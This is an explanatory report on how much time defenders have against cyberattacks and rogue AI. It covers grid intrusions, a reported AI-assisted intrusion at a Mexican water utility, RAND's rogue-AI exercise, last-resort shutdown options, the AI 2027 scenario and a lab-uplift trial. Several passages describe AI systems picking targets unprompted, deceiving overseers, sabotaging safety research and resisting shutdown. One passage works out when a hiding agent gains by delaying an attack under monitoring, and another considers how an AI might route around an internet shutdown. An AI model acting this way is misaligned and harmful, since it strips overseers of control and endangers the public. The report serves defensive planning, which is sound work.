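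The criminals had encrypted office computers, and the company stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes in case the criminals could also reach the systems that control it. Investigators later found no evidence that they had. The restart began five days later, on 12 May, after petrol stations across the south-eastern states had run dry.

An AI that ordered the shutdown the moment the ransom note appeared would have saved about an hour, and the fuel shortage would have been the same. A quick, reliable check of whether the criminals had reached the control systems could have helped far more, because it might have made the shutdown unnecessary. Blount's staff had to decide without that information, and stopping first was defensible given what an attacker in the control systems might have done.

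### Months of preparation

In all of these attacks where investigators could date the intrusion, the attackers were in the network well before the final act:

| Attack | Earliest known sign of intruders | Final act | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, three electricity companies | March 2015 | 23 December 2015 | about nine months |
| Poland, larger heat plant | between March and May 2025 | 29 December 2025 | at least seven months |
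| Poland, some wind and solar farms | 8 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | three weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline | 29 April 2021 | 7 May 2021 | eight days |

Investigators found most of these dates in logs afterwards, so the defenders could not use the time. The larger Polish plant came closest to doing so, because its security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords months before the attack. But intruders were active in the network again late in the year, and CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people. The intervals in Ukraine and at the Polish plant are far longer than the 14 days that a typical intruder goes undiscovered in Mandiant's investigations, which suggests that attackers who want to damage a grid need time to learn how it works. Ukraine's deputy energy minister said that the attackers of 2015 had collected information for at least six months.

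In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Chinese state-backed hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt energy, water, transport and communications in a crisis or a war with the United States. In Littleton, Massachusetts, the group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility before the utility found out in November 2023.

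Five years is a very long decision time, but its end is unknown because the point of no return depends on when the Chinese government orders an attack. The final act could then take minutes. If a utility needs 30 days to find and remove every trace of an intruder, its decision deadline is 30 days before an order it can't foresee, so the only safe course is to start as soon as it learns of the intruder.

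### Years to replace a transformer

If an attack destroys equipment, replacing it can take years. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, are heavy and mostly made to order. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in 2024 that utilities were waiting 80 to 210 weeks (roughly one and a half to four years) for one.

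Taking a week to decide whether to order a transformer adds about 1% to the wait, so faster decisions hardly matter at this stage. Spares matter much more. In a US government trial in 2012, engineers moved specially designed spare transformers from St Louis to Houston, installed them and switched them on in less than a week. A utility that had bought such a spare before an attack would cut its execution time from years to days.

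None of the cyberattacks above caused damage of this kind to large transformers. The 2016 attempt on the relays seems to have come closest, because relays normally prevent such damage. This is a good reason to keep relays out of reach of any remote system, including one that defenders run.

### Attempts with help from AI

The best-documented case of AI use in an attack on industrial systems is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. An unidentified attacker was using commercial AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to break into a series of Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, a security firm, uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the other victims included 11 government organisations. Gambit found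 that the attacker stole vast amounts of government data and civilian records.

The attacker got into the utility's office network, where the AI identified a system connected to the industrial equipment as a valuable target, although nobody had asked it to look for one. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, reports that the AI then recommended trying to log in and made the attempts itself. An ordinary login blocked those attempts and stopped the attack there, so nobody at the utility had to react at machine speed.

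In May 2026, after analysing more than 350 files and other traces, Dragos concluded that current AI models do not give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems, but do make those systems easier to find for an attacker already in the office network (*AI in the Breach*). The two OpenAI models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network came later, so the first half of the conclusion may no longer hold. The second half will probably hold up longer, because a model that can recognise industrial equipment unprompted saves the attacker some of the work that took months in Ukraine.

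The December attackers also hit a manufacturing company on the same day as the energy sites. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written part of the destructive program they used there. That part seems to have been intended to save time, but it ran much more slowly than a simpler version would have. Better models would presumably avoid such mistakes.

AI is therefore most likely to shorten the preparation for an attack. If it cut that from six months to six days, defenders would have a thirtieth of the time to notice the intruder. Six days would still be enough to shut the intruder out if someone received an early alert and acted on it. Speeding up the final attack would matter less, because the Ukrainian companies could not stop even attackers who were working by hand.

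### How much of the defence to automate

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that defence of the grid has to move faster than human approval allows, and they call this mismatch a "governance latency gap". In their example, a system may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while the procedures for approving this take minutes or longer. They accept that AI able to choose its own responses without a person is still largely conceptual.

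The events above only partly support them. Seconds mattered in Spain and on the machines at the Polish plant, but relays already act within milliseconds, and the attackers in Ukraine needed an hour. A fixed rule was enough in Poland. For Spain, the panel recommends automatic switching of shunt reactors and defence plans that react to rapid changes in voltage. Neither obviously requires an AI that weighs its options. People have days or months to respond before the final act, if somebody notices the preparation, and days or months after it.

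The policy paper proposes that people set firm limits on what an automated defence may do and define when it must involve a person. It also proposes that the defence keep records that investigators can check afterwards, and that countries with connected grids coordinate, because an action in one can affect its neighbours. In the paper's scenario, an AI may cut off parts of the computer network and block suspicious traffic, but it may not operate switches or change relay settings without human authorisation.

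The Polish farms kept generating after they lost contact with the grid operators, so an automatic defence could probably cut one site's remote connections for a few hours with little disruption. Doing so everywhere at once would be riskier. One of the Ukrainian companies said it responded more slowly because, without its control screens and phone lines, it could not tell where the power was out.

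Relays also strengthen the case for keeping records, because they show how decisions made in advance can go wrong unnoticed. The panel found that some Spanish generators had relays set to disconnect them at voltages lower than the rules required them to withstand. Others disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief surge pass. Nobody had corrected these settings before the blackout. An AI defence with hundreds of such settings would need more checking than a relay does.

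The panel's other proposals concern the hours after a collapse. Power stations that are supposed to restart without outside electricity should prove every three years that they can, and operators and power stations should train together at least as often. Grid operators and important power stations should have phones that work for at least 24 hours in a blackout. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

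## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

The Ukrainian electricity companies could lock intruders out of their networks without identifying them, but a government facing an attack on the whole country may need to know who is responsible, because it would respond very differently to China than to a rogue AI agent. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

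### Two turns, a week apart

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, and the players did not have to prepare. They played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor and led the discussion.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening in other countries. The players did not know who was responsible. They had to discuss the likely culprit, advise the president on a response and suggest how to prevent further attacks.

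The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. The players then recommended new actions and reviewed their earlier ones.

| Run | Current or former principals | Other current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
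|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

### The response depends on the attacker

In all four runs, players spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on it:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
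| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The choice would be hard to reverse. If the United States mobilised against China in the first week and then found out that AI agents were responsible, it would need quick help from a Chinese government that had spent the week preparing for war. But waiting was also uncomfortable, as players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

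Time spent naming the attacker therefore uses up decision time. Suppose everyone notices the first attack at once, the agents pass the point of no return ten days later, and a joint lockdown with China takes four days to arrange. The decision time is then six days. If investigators need seven days to name the attacker, officials won't know that they should call Beijing until a day after the deadline, when even an instant decision would be too late.

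A week is a plausible time for this. It took nine days to link the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks. It wants every system to have a short-term containment plan for that period before anyone deploys it.

An attack could easily be over sooner. If rogue agents doubled only every 29 to 38 hours, as Guan and colleagues' experimental worm did, there would be about 20 to 55 times as many after a week. At the pace of Palisade Research's agent, the attack could in theory be over within a day.

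Players looked for "no-regret" options, their term for responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The deadlines for these steps don't depend on naming the attacker. "No-regret" is a little generous, since isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean would still cut off its customers, but officials can reconnect a data centre much more easily than they can call off a mobilisation.

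Even these steps could take longer than the players wanted. They doubted that the United States could shut down robots and other connected machines on a large scale. They had no detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk, and would have needed help from many companies, some of them abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks needed to organise these steps.

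### How much four games can show

The exercise can't show how long it takes to name an attacker, because the designers fixed that time at one week in the script. They also gave players a definite answer at the end of the week, when real investigators might still disagree. Smith and colleagues did not report how long each group took to decide, but with two turns in two hours, no group could have deliberated for long.

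The players faced no consequences for being wrong, and only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials. In the third run, nine of the twelve were junior analysts. RAND staff picked out the main issues from notes of the discussions, so their judgement may have influenced the findings. With so few groups, the results are weak evidence of what a real president's advisers would choose.

The main finding is more reliable because it depends little on who played. A country can't easily prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would give a better idea of how much identifying the attacker sooner helps.

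Officials can lose time even when they know who the attacker is. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating what they were facing because they had not agreed beforehand when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also depended on the model's developer for information about its risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

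A real incident could combine both problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then saw signs of foreign interference.

### Three last resorts

Once RAND's players knew that the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, examined three possible last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025). He chose measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumed an AI that has spread or will soon spread across the world, can survive without people and threatens humanity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less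 dangerous than this.

| Last resort | What has to exist beforehand | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Enough suitable weapons, and a way to convince other nuclear powers that they are not under attack | No estimate; the explosions need gaps of unknown length between them |
| Global internet shutdown | Control over network operators in many countries, and a way to communicate without the internet | Possibly short for routing, once the operators are under control; about a day for the root servers; no feasible time for complete physical disconnection |
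| AI tools that fight the rogue AI | The tools themselves, which were still speculative in 2025 | Unknown |

The electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong effect over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody can predict the damage reliably, because buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be among the better protected. The pulse could also wreck power grids that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate, so the US government would first have to convince them of its intentions. The government could not undo the damage if it had wrongly blamed a rogue AI.

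A global internet shutdown would be hard because the internet has no single off switch. If the largest network operators all stopped announcing the routes that data takes through their networks, nearly the whole internet could quickly become unreachable. But the United States would first need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up other routes. Vermeer thinks it may be easier to shut down the root servers, the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, and nine of these have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. In that time, agents doubling every 50 minutes could in theory double almost 29 times. A capable AI might also avoid the lookups by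 using the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world, and some traffic would still get through by other routes. Every method of shutting down the internet would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

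Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work. One type would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. Defenders could give such a tool entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. However, a tool with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control, and strict limits to prevent this might cause it to fail.

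If nobody has built such a tool before the attack, the deadline for deciding to build it has already passed. Suppose a tool takes a year to build and test and a day to deploy, and the point of no return comes ten days after the attack begins. The decision deadline is then 10 − 365 − 1 = −356, or 356 days before the attack, and nobody would notice it passing. The deadline for agreements with foreign network operators or nuclear powers also falls before the attack if negotiating them takes longer than the attack takes to succeed.

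Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable and that prevention matters most. He also thinks planning with other countries beforehand could allow better responses, such as coordinated regional and national action. His pessimism applies only to global measures, because he deliberately left out smaller ones such as isolating networks or cutting the power to particular data centres. Governments have since been debating whether they could take even these smaller measures.

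### Can governments pull the plug?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI fast enough, although President Trump had said the month before that "we always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Officials would also have to find the machines the AI was running on. Cutting the grid supply might not stop the AI promptly, because in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

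Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on machines that officials can identify. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, doubts that lawmakers have even settled who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. In November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three new proposals from California and Congress, none yet law, and asked whether anyone had tested a shutdown procedure.

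The British government has not published a detailed plan either. A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control over AI. The minister's reply in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described research on the risk but named no coordinating mechanism or response time.

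The Labour MP Alex Sobel then proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres, or AI systems running in them, to shut down in an emergency. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). But a week later the government rejected the shutdown power, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). Vermeer's analysis supports that claim for an AI that has already spread across the world. A shutdown power could still help earlier, while the AI is running in a few data centres that officials can identify.

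*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes a framework for deciding more of the response beforehand. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from an AI that deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. Against a hostile AI, he recommends deliberate, increasingly severe steps that need approval at higher levels.

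Officials would therefore still have to work out what they were facing before choosing a response. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, although he accepts that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide. The most severe step, shutting down power and industry, could affect billions of people, so he wants officials to be extremely confident before ordering it. He concedes that they are unlikely to become that confident quickly. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

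Gruetzemacher also suggests making shutdowns less harmful, for example by protecting food and medicine supplies and adding backup power. Officials who know that hospitals can cope with a shutdown would be more willing to order one, and could do so on weaker evidence. Spare generators and medical stocks might therefore save more decision time than a faster committee meeting.

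## The AI 2027 scenario and the time that physical steps take

The last-resort measures that Vermeer examined assume an AI that can survive without people. Such an AI would need robots, factories and power stations, which it could not build as fast as it writes code. A rogue AI whose plan depends on them would therefore probably not act at machine speed. Even in the AI 2027 scenario, where the AI thinks far faster than any person, it attacks almost three years after people first suspect it.

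Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings, and the relevant one here is the "race" ending, in which AI kills almost everybody in 2030. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at intellectual work, but thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

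### From suspicion to attack

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of an AI system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it hides this from the company. An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to its internal computations improves its work on some safety research, which suggests that it had been spending effort on sabotage. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until the company knows more.

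| Date in the scenario | Event | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Safety staff suspect Agent-4 | Computing |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it | Human decision |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, a successor that serves Agent-4's goals | Computing |
| December 2027 | Last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control | Human trust |
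| 2028 | Agent-5 directs the building of robot factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Construction |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs strike a deal and create a joint successor, Consensus-1 | Negotiation, replacing old systems |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy outgrows its industrial zones | Construction |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 attacks with biological weapons, and most people die within hours | Spread of infection, then hours |

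In AI 2027, about 33 months pass between the first suspicion of the AI and its attack. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, in about two of those months, working entirely on computers. Most of the remaining time is spent winning people's trust and building factories. Agent-5 does a century's worth of thinking in the first half of 2028, while the robot economy takes about a year to double in size. At this stage the AI also depends on human workers, whom it instructs through their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

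The decision deadline falls long before the attack. Staff notice the problem in September 2027, and by the end of December it is probably too late. If going back to the older model takes a week, people have about three months to decide. The committee takes only about a month but makes the wrong choice, so deciding faster would not have helped. Its members worry that a Chinese company is two months behind, and the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Better evidence might have led them to choose differently.

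By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower people, but Consensus-1 waits about another six months because gathering more power makes success more certain. Astral Codex Ten adds that a hostile AI could move as early as 2030 because it would by then have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

### How fast factories can multiply

The warning time in AI 2027 depends heavily on how fast the robot economy grows, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors can only guess. They note that the human economy doubles about every 20 years, a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some plants and insects double in weeks. AI 2027 assumes that a robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and in somewhat less if it could trade with people.

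A robot economy that starts at 1% of the size of the human one needs about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100) to catch up. That takes more than six and a half years if it doubles every year, and about seven months if it doubles every month. The AI 2027 scenario takes less time than yearly doubling would because the AI converts existing car factories, much as governments did in the Second World War, and so starts from a larger base. Even seven months is much longer than any of the network intrusions described earlier took.

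### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenged the last part of the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He leaves aside whether AI will advance this quickly or turn hostile. He objects that the scenario makes the leading AI enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks a world with such medicine would have far better protection against disease.

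Buterin proposes reducing airborne infections with filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps, which might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they carry a disease might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would give an 18-fold cut (4 × 3 × 1.5). Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, this is true only near the top of his range, because a patient infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. After a tenfold cut, each patient would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people and the disease would keep spreading.

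He also expects constant sequencing of viruses in the environment, similar to what Esvelt proposes, to expose an attack that spreads silently. He concedes that a war fought with such weapons would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose.

Buterin expects defenders against hacking to win in the end, because software makers will be able to search their code with the same AI that attackers use and fix the flaws before release. He accepts that attackers would have the advantage at first, and that he is more optimistic than most experts. The events of 2026 look like that first phase, because AI found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them and OpenAI's models took over a hardened test network.

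He would counter an AI that talks people out of defending themselves by giving them their own AI assistants, which run on their devices and are loyal only to them. He thinks it may be enough at first to give these assistants to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

Buterin says this depends on three conditions. Local authorities, or their own AIs, must control physical security in their areas. The hostile AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

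### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025) replied the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In his scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal assistants don't exist. Another participant, Abram Demski, made the wider point that AI would produce all of these defences, and in the scenario the best AIs have joined forces against people. If a filter or sensor could stop the attack, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

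Tom Davidson, who has written about AI takeovers, suggests that a company could try to catch an AI withholding defences by asking it for the 50 most promising ones and asking human experts for their own list. A great idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo thinks the AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out only the few that would stop it, and that people would never agree that the gaps proved anything. Lukas Finnveden, also in the discussion, believes pressure from a whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he imagines leaders who trust the AI and a few worried employees who don't.

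Davidson's test takes few resources and is worth running, but it works only for ideas that human experts can think of and judge. It could not reveal that the AI had designed a sensor to miss one particular threat.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still protect people. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack by preparing for it. But he expects the leading company to have absorbed or defeated its rivals by then, and fears that a six-month lag would be too long. Davidson replies that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month lag matters little.

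Who is right depends on the doubling time. If both sides' robot economies double every year, an attacker with a six-month lead has an economy about 1.4 times the size of the defender's, compared with 64 times if they double every month. In the scenario the doubling time is around a year, which favours Davidson. His argument would fail for an attack that runs entirely on computers, because a lead of a few days could then be decisive.

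A rival AI might not be friendly to people, either. Finnveden thinks several hostile AIs would probably cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson thinks one of them might side with people instead, because governments can offer it a deal and have courts to make the offer credible. Kokotajlo adds that good defences in one country might not be enough. France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories.

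Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubts that people build defences in time. He points out that even COVID-19 didn't lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. The lack of an approved vaccine in the 2026 Ebola outbreak gives his view some support.

Kokotajlo expects real events to be messier than his story, and more like a war than a single clean strike. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether power over AI will become concentrated, and has little to do with filters and vaccines themselves.

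### What intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses the limits of intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mainly about the benefits of AI. In a passage reposted on the blog Brothers Judd, he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it equally implausible that social obstacles or a shortage of real-world data would make superhuman intelligence nearly useless. He expects the truth to lie between these two views and to vary by task.

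The essay lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of them over time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discusses the dangers of the same kind of AI, one smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so the same limits should apply to an AI that attacks people.

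Bottlenecks slow computer work as well. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain runs copies of an AI that together equal 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed. Its research goes only about four times faster, because the work still has to wait for experiments and each extra programmer adds less.

RAND tested how far these limits would protect people from extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. The team examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

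| Route | What it would take | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Launching all of the more than 12,000 warheads | A catastrophe, but some people would survive |
| Pathogens | Several diseases together, spread worldwide, and a way to reach people who isolate themselves | Extinction is possible |
| Warming gases far stronger than carbon dioxide | A few hundred million tonnes, made without anyone stopping it | Extinction is possible |

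Vermeer's article gives no durations, but its quantities allow a rough estimate of how long the gases would take to make. The gases weigh less than the plastic that people produce in a year, so an industry as large as the plastics industry could make them in under a year, while one a tenth of that size might need most of a decade. Either industry would be hard to hide from international monitors for that long.

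The team concluded that, for any of the routes, the AI would need to have human extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and be able to keep running without them. The ability to run without people probably takes longest to acquire. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's warning that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

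Extinction is a very demanding standard, however. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A government trying to prevent most of the harm would need to act long before the AI began searching for survivors. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could also skip the years needed to build robots to replace the humans who maintain it. Defenders should therefore plan for less time than RAND's requirements imply.

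### Eight weeks in a laboratory

An AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, that measured how much AI helps people who have never done such work. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Three core tasks together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

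A random half could use the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off.

| Result after eight weeks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Finished the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who came to at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

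AI made no significant difference to the main result, but only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

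AI helps much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. METR (2026) notes that one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. Test accuracy and laboratory success are different measures, but the gap suggests that knowledge was only part of what the novices lacked. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

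Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overestimate hands-on skill as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined novice can succeed, but the trial is better evidence of how often novices do. Its result is also somewhat concerning, because nine people with little experience and no teacher completed the core tasks in at most 156 hours of laboratory time.

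The models were also from mid-2025. Some of their failures were mistakes in analysing genetic sequences, a computer task that newer models presumably do better. Manual lab skills would improve more slowly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

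Automated laboratories could matter more than better advice. Robots there carry out experiments ordered by software, and some companies already let customers run experiments remotely. The user needs no manual skill, so the large advantage AI gives in on-screen work might extend to experiments. Cells would still take as long to grow, and the company running the laboratory would have a record of every order, which would give someone a chance to notice misuse.

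### Does a slower attack give people more time?

The evidence supports the argument that physical steps lengthen an attack, but those steps may happen before the attack begins, at someone else's expense. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that people may soon own millions of capable robots, each "a software update away" from obeying an enemy. A rogue agent could take over these robots at machine speed, after manufacturers had already spent years building them. Vermeer and colleagues recommend making robots secure and specialised from the start, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They think it will probably be too late to do this once the robots are in use.

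A long attack also gives a warning only if people see the steps and understand them. In *AI 2027* the factories are plainly visible, and investors and governments welcome them because they bring wealth and weapons. Defenders have missed slow preparation in real cases too, such as the nine months that attackers spent inside Ukrainian electricity companies. Physical steps help defenders in one way, by involving outsiders. Participants in the laboratory trial had to request their materials, and a real attacker would have to order them from a supplier. Suppliers can refuse or report unusual orders, but only if they check for them.

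An agent may also choose to go slowly so that nobody notices, as human spies already do. Whether that makes sense depends on how likely people are to find it out. If discovery would ruin its plan, the agent should wait another month as long as

(1 − chance of discovery that month) × chance of success after waiting > chance of success now

Suppose another month of preparation raises the agent's chance of success from 90% to 91%. If the chance of discovery in that month is 0.5%, waiting gives a 0.995 × 91% = 90.5% chance of success, so the agent waits. If the chance of discovery is 2%, waiting gives 89.2%, so the agent does better to attack at once. Closer monitoring could therefore lead the agent to attack sooner. Defenders still benefit because the agent is less prepared, but they should have their response ready before they tighten the monitoring.

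OpenAI's agents showed no such patience in their five-and-a-half-day campaign in July 2026. But an agent that hides well would leave less evidence, so known incidents may be a poor guide to how common this behaviour is.

Physical defences are also slow. Replacing a large transformer can take four years, and the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. If fitting buildings with the filters and lamps that Buterin describes takes three years, a government in the scenario has to start by June 2027 to finish before the attack in June 2030. The first suspicion of Agent-4 comes in September 2027, so the decision time is minus three months.

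If the work takes two years, the government has nine months to start it, until June 2028. In practice it has about three months, because after December 2027 Agent-5 advises most senior officials and could delay or weaken the programme. RAND has studied respirators, air cleaning and detection networks for a "silent" pathogen that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms. Like Esvelt, it wants protection for essential workers to be planned in advance. An existing stock of respirators is also much harder for an AI to sabotage than one the AI would have to design.

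### Harms that need no physical step

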